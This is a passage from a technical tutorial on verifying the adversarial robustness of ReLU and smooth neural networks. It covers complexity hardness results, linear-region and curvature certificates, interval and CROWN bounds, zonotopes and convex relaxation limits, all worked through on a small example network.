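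Approximating the margin instead of the radius is also hard. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network over a region is hard for every multiplicative factor. Even an estimate that is off by a factor of a million has the right sign, and if the output is the rival's score minus the correct class's score, that sign determines whether the rival can win.

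### Does it help to have few inputs or few layers?

The 3-SAT network needs one input for every variable, so large formulas require many inputs. Networks with few inputs are still easy to verify, up to a point.

Each first-layer neuron changes state along a line if there are two inputs, and along a flat surface (a hyperplane) if there are more. A plane cut by n lines has at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, this gives at most 5,051 linear regions, far fewer than the 2^100 combinations of states. With d inputs, the number of pieces is at most of order n^d. Within each piece the next layer's neurons are again separated by flat boundaries, so n of them cut it into at most order n^d smaller pieces. If ℓ counts the layers including the output layer, which has no ReLUs, there are ℓ − 1 such steps, and the network has at most on the order of

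n^((ℓ−1)d)

linear regions. An algorithm can list them all and solve a linear program on each. For fixed d and ℓ this takes polynomial time, but the exponent rises quickly. With five inputs and 50 neurons per layer, the formula gives about 3 × 10^8 for one hidden layer and about 10^17 for two. For an image with 784 pixels it is no help at all.

A cleverer algorithm might keep d out of the exponent of N, the input size. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable in d if an algorithm can solve it in time equal to some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of N. For d = 10 and N = 1,000, a running time of 2^d · N² is about 10^9 steps, while N^d is 10^30.

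In parameterized complexity, a W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as finding k nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other, with k as the parameter. Nobody has found a fixed-parameter algorithm for that problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. The classes W[2], W[3] and so on contain problems that are presumably harder.

Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network's output is positive anywhere is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d, even with one hidden layer. With ℓ layers it is W[ℓ−1]-hard. They also derive a limit on running times from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved assumption that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with v variables in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than v. This is stronger than assuming that P and NP differ, which would still allow a running time of 2^√v. If the hypothesis is true, the exponent of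 N in the running time has to grow in proportion to d for any fixed number of layers. Listing all the linear regions is then essentially optimal, since a better algorithm could improve the exponent by at most a constant factor.

The proof for one hidden layer encodes a large search problem in a few inputs. The problem is to choose one node of each colour from a graph with k colours, so that every two of them are joined by an edge. The network has k inputs, one per colour, and the value of each input selects a node of that colour. Each node is assigned a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. If the red nodes are 1 and 2 and the blue nodes are 4 and 8, the sums of a red and a blue node are 5, 9, 6 and 10, so each sum identifies one pair.

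Three ReLUs can produce a narrow spike that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The network has a spike at each node's number and another at the sum of each connected pair's numbers. For instance, if red 1 and blue 8 are connected, there is a spike where the red and blue inputs add up to 9. The output is the sum of all the spikes. It reaches its maximum of k + k(k − 1)/2 only if every input selects a node and every pair of selected nodes is connected. If the graph has no such group of nodes, the output stays at least 1 below that maximum. The relevant inputs all fit in a box, which the same rescaling as before can turn into a ball of any radius.

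Limiting only the number of inputs does not make the problem easy either. If the number of layers can grow, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for a network with a single input. (Froese and colleagues prove similar results for computing Lipschitz constants.)

### Do hard networks survive a little noise?

These hard networks all have precisely chosen weights, so any small change to the weights might make them easy to verify. That would explain why practical queries are often easy. The simplex method for linear programming behaves similarly. It can take exponential time on specially built problems, but Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that its expected running time becomes polynomial once small random noise is added to the numbers in the problem. They used smoothed analysis, which averages the running time over the noise but still assumes the worst starting problem.

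*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) applies it to verification. Every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the result is rounded to a fine grid and limited to the range from −2 to 2. The input box and output threshold do not change. The theorem covers networks whose original weights and biases lie between −1 and 1, with σ fixed at 2^−11, about 0.0005. The paper proves that no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every such starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most researchers consider that about as unlikely as P = NP. The result again needs only one hidden layer, with at most three inputs to each neuron.

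The 3-SAT network earlier in this section is not enough to prove this. The minimum of P can differ by as little as 1 between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, however many clauses there are. With thousands of clauses, small errors in all the weights could add up to more than that. Soltanalian therefore starts from Håstad's stronger result that it is NP-hard even to tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses.

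With q clauses, the maximum output of his network is q/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.3q if it is of the second kind. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a gap of about 0.017q on either side. The effect of the noise also grows with q, but its expected size is at most about 0.009q. The noise therefore changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−q/8), which is negligible for large formulas. A verifier that was fast on the noisy networks would quickly solve the original NP-hard problem.

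This is a technical report, and Soltanalian acknowledges that he made substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text. He checked the formula for the maximum output against an exact solver on 18 random instances, and the two agreed up to rounding error. This agreement supports the construction but not the complexity claim, which depends on the proof.

The noise is small compared with the weights, so the theorem leaves open whether larger noise would make verification easy. It also gives no estimate of how long a verifier takes on trained networks. Soltanalian lists properties that could still allow polynomial-time verification, including monotonicity, a fixed number of inputs, few unstable neurons, and margins produced by training. The result rules out the explanation that easy cases exist because hard networks depend on exact coincidences among their weights.

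### What "tractable" can mean here

A small number of unstable neurons limits the worst-case work of local verification, which a small radius alone doesn't do. If the verifier's bounds leave k neurons not proven stable, solving at most 2^k linear programs settles a query, and each takes polynomial time. Local verification is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in k. For k = 20, there are at most about a million linear programs, however many stable neurons the network has. We count every neuron not proven stable because finding exactly which neurons are unstable can itself be a hard verification problem.

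This guarantee covers only part of what verifiers achieve in practice. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier averaged a few seconds per image on a network for which the bound still allowed far too many cases to enumerate. No theorem in this section predicts that speed, which was observed on particular trained networks at a particular radius. Li and Nguyen's rewritten networks show that it can disappear even when the function stays the same. Local verification is therefore tractable in the sense that queries with few unstable neurons can be solved quickly and many others turn out to be quick in practice, but a complete verifier can't be relied on to finish in reasonable time on every network.

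## What if the classifier is linear, or almost linear, near the input?

Networks that are hard to verify have many creases, where a ReLU switches on or off and the slope changes abruptly. A margin without creases is much easier to handle. If it is linear, a single division gives the true radius, and if its slope changes slowly, solving a quadratic equation gives a certified radius.

### A margin that is linear everywhere

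Suppose the margin is m(x) = w·x + b for every input x, as in a two-class linear classifier. Moving from x0 to x0 + δ changes the margin by exactly w·δ, so we need the minimum of w·δ when ‖δ‖ is at most ε.

Under ℓ∞, the calculation is the same as in the neuron stability test. The worst δ moves every entry by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights.

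Under ℓ2, the entries share a budget, and the worst δ points directly against w, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. Under ℓ1, the worst δ spends the whole budget on the largest weight, for a drop of ε·max|w_j|. All three are cases of the dual norm:

‖w‖* = the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The minimum margin over the ball is m(x0) − ε‖w‖*, and it reaches zero at

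ε = |w·x0 + b| / ‖w‖*.

This is the true radius. By Hölder's inequality, w·δ is never below −‖δ‖·‖w‖*, so no smaller perturbation can change the class. The worst δ attains that bound, so the radius cannot be any larger. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits the underlying result, the ℓp projection of a point onto a hyperplane, to a 1997 paper by Melachrinoudis.

With w = (3, 4) and a margin of 1, the radius is 1/7 under ℓ∞, 1/5 under ℓ2 and 1/4 under ℓ1. The differences grow with the number of input dimensions. With 784 pixels, each given a weight of 0.01, and the same margin, the ℓ2 radius is 1/0.28, about 3.6, but the ℓ∞ radius is only 1/7.84, about 0.13. Each pixel has little effect alone, but changing all of them by 0.13 is enough to change the class. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that for a linear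 classifier with two classes, switching norms multiplies every radius by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which inputs are more robust than others.

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own w and b, and the true radius is the smallest of the resulting distances. The nearest decision boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. For example, a rival scoring 1 below the top class with ‖w‖* = 1 has its boundary at distance 1, while one scoring 2 below with ‖w‖* = 4 has its boundary at distance 0.5.

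### A margin that is linear only nearby

A ReLU network is linear inside the linear region that contains x0, so the formula holds as long as the ball stays in that region. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, turned this into a certificate. Run the network at x0 and record which ReLUs are on. With these states fixed, the input to every neuron, even in deep layers, is an affine function of x. The dual-norm formula then gives the distance at which each neuron would switch. (For a first-layer neuron, this is the stability test solved for ε.)

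The smallest of these distances, d_B, is how far the region extends around x0. Applying the formula to the margin gives another distance, d_D, at which the class would change if the network stayed linear beyond the region. If d_D is no larger than d_B, d_D is the true radius. Otherwise, the certified radius is d_B.

For the two-input network at x0 = (1, 0.5), d_B is 0.25 under ℓ∞, because the second ReLU becomes unstable beyond that radius. Inside the linear region the margin is 2·x2, which is at least 0.5 on this ball. The margin is 1 at x0, and its gradient (0, 2) has dual norm 2, so d_D = 1/2. This happens to be the true radius, but the argument proves robustness only up to 0.25, because a ball of radius 0.5 leaves the region. Under ℓ2, d_B is 0.5/√2, about 0.35.

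### Why a gradient at one point certifies nothing

A small change to the network shows why we can't safely use 0.5 as the certified radius. Suppose we add a third hidden neuron, ReLU(0.25 − x2), and subtract 8 times its output from the margin. The neuron is off throughout the ball of radius 0.25, so the region, the margin at x0 and the gradient there do not change, and d_D is still 0.5. But below x2 = 0.25 the margin near x0 is now 10·x2 − 2, which reaches zero at x2 = 0.2. The true radius is therefore only 0.3, so the certificate of 0.25 is still correct but a claim of 0.5 would be false.

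The crease can also be much closer to x0. If the extra neuron is ReLU(0.49 − x2) and its weight is −96, the class changes at x2 = 0.48, which is 0.02 away. We can make the true radius as small as we like by increasing the weight and moving the crease closer, without changing the margin or the gradient at x0. Those two values are compatible with any positive radius up to 0.5, so they can't certify any radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) likewise notes that a margin is no evidence of robustness unless we also know a limit on how fast it can fall.

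The gradient is still useful for attacks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the duality that gives the distance to a linear boundary also gives the best attack on a linear approximation. Under ℓ∞, this attack changes each input coordinate by ε according to the sign of its gradient entry.

### Training for large linear regions

In ordinary networks, Croce and colleagues found the regions too small for meaningful guarantees. They therefore trained networks with the penalty

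max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D),

which pushes the edge of the region and the decision boundary away from each training input until they reach the target distances γ_B and γ_D. (For misclassified inputs, d_D counts as negative.) The table gives the share of test inputs for which the method found the exact ℓ2 radius.

| Data and network | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
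| Traffic signs, 1 hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs, 10 hidden layers | 0.14% | 94.86% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 1 hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% |

The success on traffic signs did not carry over to MNIST or to convolutional networks. But even where the region was too small to give the exact radius, enlarging it helped other verifiers because more neurons were stable. In one comparison on MNIST, an exact solver took almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images for an ordinary network and settled about 1% of them. For networks trained with the penalty, it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3%.

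Exact radii also let us measure how close an attack comes to finding the smallest adversarial perturbation. On the traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, Croce and colleagues compared the exact radii with the sizes of the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the strongest at the time. The attack's perturbation was at least 10% larger than necessary for 18.5% of the test images, and 235% larger in the worst case.

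A follow-up, *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019), used the geometry of a linear region to certify every ℓp norm at once. The edges of the region and the decision boundary inside it are flat, so if they don't intersect an ℓ1 ball or an ℓ∞ ball around x0, they also don't intersect any line segment between the two balls. The shape formed by all these segments can contain a much larger ℓ2 ball than either original ball does. For an image with 784 pixels, an ℓ1 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 1/28, and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. Together they guarantee an ℓ2 radius of 1/√10, about 0.32.

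### A margin that bends slowly

Some networks replace ReLU with a smooth activation, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−z) or softplus, ln(1 + e^z). Their margins are not linear on any ball, but we may be able to bound their curvature. Let g be the gradient of the margin at x0, and suppose that the margin has curvature at most K, meaning that its gradient changes by at most K times the ℓ2 distance moved.

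Move in a straight line from x0 to x0 + δ. After a fraction t of the way, the gradient differs from g by at most Kt‖δ‖, so the rate at which the margin changes with t differs from g·δ by at most Kt‖δ‖². Adding this up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives a total error of at most K‖δ‖²/2. Since g·δ is at least −‖g‖·‖δ‖, every point within distance r of x0 has a margin of at least

m(x0) − ‖g‖r − Kr²/2.

Setting this to zero and solving for r gives the certified radius:

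r = (−‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2K·m(x0))) / K.

With m(x0) = 1, ‖g‖ = 1 and K = 2, this radius is (−1 + √5)/2, or about 0.618. A linear margin with the same gradient would have a radius of 1, so allowing for curvature reduces the radius by about 0.382. We can't certify a larger radius from these three numbers alone, because the one-variable function 1 − x − x² has these values at x = 0 and reaches zero at about x = 0.618.

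*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) derives the formula for every ℓp norm, using the dual norm for the gradient. It also shows that if K is small enough, the formula certifies at least as much as a Lipschitz bound, which limits only the slope.

### How to bound the curvature

K has to hold everywhere in the ball, so measuring the curvature at sample points is not enough. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derive a bound from the weights. Consider a network with one hidden layer, whose margin is a constant plus a sum of terms v_i·σ(w_i·x + b_i), where σ is the activation. Its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is

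Σ_i v_i σ″(w_i·x + b_i) w_i w_iᵀ.

Only σ″ depends on x, and it ranges from 0 to 0.25 for softplus and from about −0.096 to 0.096 for the sigmoid. Replacing each σ″ by its worst value gives two fixed matrices, one above the Hessian and one below it at every input. Their extreme eigenvalues bound the curvature.

If we replace each ReLU in the two-input network with softplus, the margin becomes softplus(x1 + x2) − softplus(x1 − x2). The method gives a curvature bound of K = 0.5. At x0 the margin is 0.727 and the gradient has length 1.453, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.464. The class changes at x2 = 0, as before, so the true radius is still 0.5.

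### Why this fails for ReLU

In the original network, the gradient of the margin jumps from (0, 2) to (1, 1) across the line x2 = x1. Points on opposite sides of the line can be arbitrarily close, but their gradients still differ by √2, so no finite K exists. Measuring the curvature at individual points would wrongly suggest K = 0, because the curvature is zero everywhere except on the creases. Using that value would bring back the false certificate of 0.5 for the network with the extra neuron.

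We can see the bound break down by making softplus sharper. The function softplus(βz)/β approaches ReLU as β grows, and K grows in proportion to β:

| β | K | Certified ℓ2 radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.464 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.349 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.164 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.059 | 0.5 |

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi bound each ReLU by quadratic functions over the ball and combine these into a quadratic lower bound on the margin. On an MNIST network, their method certified an average radius of 0.592, compared with 0.501 for CROWN, which uses linear bounds. Their method was slower, taking about 2.3 seconds per image instead of 0.14.

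### Does the bound survive depth?

Singla and Feizi's bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices layer by layer, and it becomes very loose as networks get deeper. They compared it with the largest curvature found at test images, averaged over pairs of classes, on sigmoid networks trained on adversarial examples. With two layers, counting the output layer, the bound was 72 and the largest curvature found was 7. With four layers, the bound was 343,582 and the largest curvature found was 87. At K = 343,582, even a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of less than 0.008.

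The remedy is to penalise the bound during training. The results are for MNIST networks with sigmoid activations, trained without adversarial examples, and certified accuracy is measured at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

| Layers | Curvature penalty | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Mean radius, curvature | Mean radius, CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 98.37% | 54.17% | 0.485 | 0.284 |
| 2 | yes | 98.08% | 83.53% | 0.847 | 0.325 |
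| 3 | no | 98.37% | 0.00% | 0.069 | 0.246 |
| 3 | yes | 97.71% | 88.33% | 1.078 | 0.398 |
| 4 | no | 98.39% | 0.00% | 0.005 | 0.195 |
| 4 | yes | 97.41% | 89.61% | 1.053 | 0.406 |

Without the penalty, the curvature method beat CROWN only on the shallowest network. With the penalty, its certified radii were more than twice as large as CROWN's at every depth, and clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

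These radii come from a search that uses the gradient at many points, so they can be larger than the closed formula allows. However, Singla and Feizi computed them only against the class with the second-highest score. Randomly chosen rival classes were further away on average, but for a particular image another rival may be closer, so a full certificate would have to check all nine.

Entesari and colleagues bound the curvature one layer at a time. If a function h applies g and then f, the chain rule gives

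K_h ≤ L_f·K_g + K_f·L_g²,

where L is a bound on the slope. This extends the method to convolutional and residual networks. It also covers activations such as ELU, whose slope changes continuously but whose second derivative does not exist at zero. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network trained with their curvature penalty had a clean accuracy of 62.1% and a certified accuracy of 52.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14. A competing method based on Lipschitz bounds reached 60.6% and 42.7% with the same architecture. The penalty was less of a clear gain for a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, where it raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 46.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 57.2% to 53.2%.

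A curvature bound can also prove that a counterexample exists. After a step of length r directly against the gradient, the margin is at most m(x0) − ‖g‖r + Kr²/2, so the class must change if this bound is negative. For the softplus version of the two-input network, the bound becomes negative just beyond r = 0.553. Combined with the certificate, this places the true radius between 0.464 and 0.553 without running an attack. Entesari and colleagues used both bounds on a CIFAR-10 network and concluded that between 47.16% and 49.74% of test images were classified correctly and robust at radius 36/255. PGD gave a tighter upper limit of 48.46%, the share of images that withstood the attack.

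## How do bounds on each neuron give a fast, incomplete proof?

A ReLU network has no finite curvature bound, but we can always bound its neurons. If a neuron's input stays between l and u on the ball, we can bound its output, and we can repeat this layer by layer until we have a bound on the margin. The methods in this section are fast because they do this without splitting any unstable ReLU into cases. They are sound but incomplete, because each step keeps every value the network can reach but may also include values it can't.

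### Intervals, one layer at a time

Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Suppose the inputs to an affine map lie between the vectors l and u. Let c = (l + u)/2 be the midpoint of that range and r = (u − l)/2 its half-width. With weights W and constants b, the outputs lie in the range

Wc + b ± |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This is the calculation behind the first-layer stability test, repeated at every layer. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the range of its output.

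For the two-input network at ε = 0.4 in the ℓ∞ norm, the steps are:

| Quantity | Range for A | Range for B |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU | [0.7, 2.3] | [−0.3, 1.3] |
| Score | [0.7, 2.3] | [0, 1.3] |

The margin is the score of A minus the score of B, so IBP puts it between 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6 and 2.3 − 0 = 2.3. The true range is [0.2, 1.8], so the network is robust at this radius, but IBP can't prove it because its lower bound is negative. At radius ε, IBP's lower bound is 1 − 4ε, which is positive only for ε below 0.25, half the true radius.

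IBP loses precision because it bounds the two scores separately, although both depend on the same input. The score of A is lowest at (0.6, 0.1) and the score of B is highest at (1.4, 0.1). IBP combines these two extremes, although no input has x1 equal to both 0.6 and 1.4. ReLU does not cause this loss. At ε = 0.2, both neurons are stable and the network is affine on the ball, but IBP still gives a lower bound of 0.2 when the true minimum is 0.6.

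These errors build up over several layers, as Xiao and colleagues showed by counting unstable neurons. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* also reports that the bounds can be quite weak for general networks, although suitable training can make them tight.

### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

A better method keeps the relation between a neuron's input z and its output y. For a stable ReLU, this relation is a straight line, either y = z or y = 0. For an unstable one, with l < 0 < u, the graph has a crease at zero. The triangle relaxation allows every point that satisfies

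y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality describes the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together, the three inequalities define the smallest convex set that contains the graph. They are linear, so a linear program can use them.

The chord meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and is furthest above it at the crease. At z = 0 the ReLU returns zero, so the largest gap is the height of the chord there:

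−ul/(u − l).

For a fixed width u − l, this is largest when l = −u, where it equals a quarter of the width. It falls to zero as either l or u approaches zero, where the neuron becomes stable.

The second ReLU of the two-input network has l = 0.5 − 2ε and u = 0.5 + 2ε, so its gap is ε − 1/(16ε). The gap is 0.375 at ε = 0.5, about 0.244 at ε = 0.4, about 0.092 at ε = 0.3, and zero at ε = 0.25. A smaller ball therefore reduces both the number of unstable neurons and the error from each one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a verifier that uses this by dividing an undecided region into smaller ones.

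### Linear bounds traced back to the input

Solving a linear program for every neuron is slow. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which needs only matrix multiplications. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that DeepPoly is another name for the same mathematics.

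CROWN works backwards from the margin, which it writes as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To get a lower bound, it replaces each unstable ReLU by a line:

- If the ReLU has a positive weight, CROWN uses a line that is never above it, αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1.
- If the weight is negative, CROWN uses the chord, which is never below it.

Stable ReLUs are already linear on the ball, so they need no approximation. Replacing a layer's unstable ReLUs with linear bounds gives a lower bound on the output that is linear in that layer's ReLU inputs. Substituting the affine map makes the bound linear in the previous layer's outputs, and repeating these steps back to the network's input x gives a bound a·x + c that holds on the whole ball. Its minimum there is a·x0 + c − ε‖a‖*, by the same dual-norm formula as for a linear classifier. CROWN finds the range [l, u] of every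 earlier neuron the same way, by treating that neuron as the output.

In the two-input network at ε = 0.4, the first ReLU is always on and contributes x1 + x2. The second is unstable and has weight −1, so we use its chord, 0.8125·(x1 − x2) + 0.24375. This gives

m(x) ≥ 0.1875·x1 + 1.8125·x2 − 0.24375.

The right-hand side is smallest at (0.6, 0.1), where it equals 0.05. This bound certifies the network at a radius where IBP gave −0.6. Most of the improvement comes from x1, whose contributions to the two scores nearly cancel when we write both in terms of the input. The remaining error comes from the chord, which is 0.65 at (0.6, 0.1), where the ReLU returns 0.5.

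For ε between 0.25 and 0.75, the same steps give a bound of 1.25 − 3ε, which is positive when ε is below 5/12 (about 0.417). Below ε = 0.25, both neurons are stable and the bound is exact. Using the ℓ2 norm changes only the neuron ranges and the final dual norm, and gives a bound of about 0.19 at ε = 0.4.

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues' program computed a certified radius for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

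### Choosing the lower slope

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid line below the ReLU. One way to choose α is to minimise the area between the line and the ReLU, which is αl²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. The total is smallest at α = 1 if u is larger than −l, and at α = 0 if u is smaller. CROWN adapts the slope to each neuron's range, whereas an earlier method, Fast-Lin, always makes the lower line parallel to the chord. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN certifies radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's.

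But the slope that suits one neuron may not suit the network. Suppose the margin is

0.5 + ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t),

where t ranges from −1 to 2. This is 0.5 + |t|, so its minimum is 0.5. The area rule chooses slope 1 for the first ReLU and slope 0 for the second, which gives the lower bound 0.5 + t. At t = −1 this is −0.5, and the proof fails. IBP gives the exact answer here, because neither ReLU can be negative, so linear bounds are not always tighter than intervals. If we instead give both ReLUs the same slope, the terms αt and −αt cancel and the linear bound is exact too.

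In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use an optimiser to choose the slopes. Their method, now known as α-CROWN, improves the lower bound by following its gradient with respect to all the slopes. Every choice of slopes gives a sound bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time. For fixed neuron ranges, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program with all the triangles. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than this program because it can also use the slopes to narrow the neuron ranges in earlier layers, which the program keeps fixed.

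(Optimising the slope doesn't improve the lower bound for the two-input network, which uses only the chord.)

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is another way to remember shared dependence. It describes a set by a centre and a list of directions, called generators. Each generator has its own coefficient, which can take any value between −1 and 1. At ε = 0.4 the inputs are

x1 = 1 + 0.4·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.4·e2.

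The verifier carries the coefficients e1 and e2 through the network. As Athavale and colleagues explain, affine maps lose no precision, because they only change the centre and the generators. Stable ReLUs lose none either. For each unstable ReLU, the verifier adds a new generator to represent the error.

The standard ReLU step encloses the graph between the chord and a parallel line through the origin. For the second ReLU, this gives

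ReLU(x1 − x2) = 0.528 + 0.325·e1 − 0.325·e2 + 0.122·e3,

with e3 as the new coefficient. Subtracting this from 1.5 + 0.4·e1 + 0.4·e2 gives the margin:

0.972 + 0.075·e1 + 0.725·e2 − 0.122·e3.

Its minimum is 0.05, the same as CROWN's, because both methods use the chord. Its maximum is about 1.89, while the linear bound with slope 1 gives the exact maximum, 1.8. The upper bound would matter if another layer followed, because the verifier needs both ends of each neuron's range.

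Two tools in the 2025 verification competition, CORA and PyRAT, still rely on zonotopes (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

### How the costs compare

We can estimate the work by counting multiplications in a fully connected network with d inputs and L layers of n neurons each, k of them unstable:

| Method | Approximate work |
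|---|---|
| IBP | 2Ln² multiplications |
| Zonotopes | up to Ln²(d + k) multiplications |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | L²n³ multiplications |
| α-CROWN | the work of CROWN at every optimisation step |
| Linear programs for all neuron ranges | 2Ln linear programs |

IBP needs two matrix-vector products per layer. CROWN traces a whole layer of neurons back through all the earlier layers, so it multiplies matrices by matrices, and its running time grows with the square of the depth. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, IBP needs about 20 million multiplications and CROWN about 100 billion. Graphics processors handle these products well, but linear programs are much harder to run in parallel on them.

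### How much does the best single-neuron relaxation leave unproved?

Better slopes and tighter neuron ranges can improve these bounds only up to a point. In the two-input network, 1.25 − 3ε is already the best bound the triangle relaxation allows. The network is robust for radii between 5/12 and 0.5, but no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can prove it.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* shows that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers, including IBP, CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotopes. Some verifiers instead search directly for the best provable lower bound by solving a dual problem. The paper proves that the dual approaches it considers have the same limit.

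To measure how much the limit matters in practice, the researchers computed the best single-neuron relaxation exactly. They solved linear programs to find the lower and upper bounds on every neuron, then another for each rival class. They tested fully connected and convolutional networks trained normally, on PGD examples, or by minimising a certified bound. The experiments took over 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

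The table gives results for fully connected MNIST networks. The first two percentages are the shares of test images without a certificate, including misclassified ones. The last is the true share of test images that are misclassified or have a counterexample in the ball, given as a range if the exact solver ran out of time on some images.

| Hidden layers, training | ε | Fast linear bounds | Best single-neuron relaxation | True share |
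|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 100, ordinary | 0.02 | 35.11% | 26.41% | 10.16–13.48% |
| 2 of 100, PGD examples | 0.03 | 13.40% | 10.04% | 4.18–5.78% |
| 2 of 100, PGD examples | 0.1 | 71.34% | 61.59% | 16.25–34.37% |
| 1 of 500, PGD examples | 0.1 | 67.50% | 60.14% | 14.36–30.81% |
| 2 of 100, certified bound | 0.1 | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% |

In the third row, the best relaxation certified about 10% more of the images than the fast bounds did, but it failed to certify at least another 27% that were correctly classified and robust. The network with one hidden layer has exact neuron ranges, so its gap must come from the triangles rather than from errors passed on from earlier layers.

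The last row shows that the gap depends on training, since the relaxation loses little precision on a network trained against a certified bound. The certified radii show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the radii at which PGD succeeded were 1.5 to 2 times the certified radii, while on MNIST the ratio was below 1.5 for networks trained this way.

### Relaxing several variables together

The triangle describes a ReLU's output as a function of one number, z. For the second ReLU in the two-input network, we can instead relax the output over x1 and x2 together. At ε = 0.4, the following inequality holds on the whole ball:

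ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ x1 − 0.625·x2 − 0.0375.

To check this, we need only test the four corners of the box, since the left side is convex and the right side is linear. The two sides are equal at three corners, and at the fourth, (1.4, 0.9), the right side is larger. Subtracting the right side from x1 + x2 gives

m(x) ≥ 1.625·x2 + 0.0375,

which is 0.2 at x2 = 0.1. This is the true minimum, so the gap has disappeared with the ReLU still unsplit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) bases two verification algorithms on relaxing a single neuron over several inputs. The faster one outperformed the strongest possible algorithm restricted to triangles.

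Multi-neuron relaxations bound several ReLUs jointly, which helps when their inputs are related. For example, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) always equals t. Li and Nguyen used this pair to add unstable neurons without changing the function. If t ranges from −1 to 1, two separate triangles allow each output to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 at t = 0, so the difference could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of 0. The smallest convex set containing all possible values of t and both outputs keeps the difference equal to t.

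The first such method, k-ReLU, relaxes up to k unstable ReLUs together. In one comparison in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021), it certified 506 regions, while a verifier based on single-neuron relaxation certified 316. k-ReLU wouldn't improve the bound for the two-input network at ε = 0.4, because that network has only one unstable neuron and k-ReLU would reduce to the ordinary triangle relaxation.

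Computing the smallest convex set for a group becomes slow as the group grows. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) approximates it instead, and also handles activations other than ReLU. It certified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation that ranges from −1 to 1.

### Could another network for the same function avoid the gap?

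Two networks can compute the same function but get different bounds, so Baader and colleagues ask which functions have at least one ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every input box. For piecewise linear functions of one input, such a network exists for every monotone function with IBP, but not for every convex one. One exists for every monotone function and every convex function with the triangle relaxation or DeepPoly. If a whole layer is relaxed jointly, one exists for every piecewise linear function of one input.

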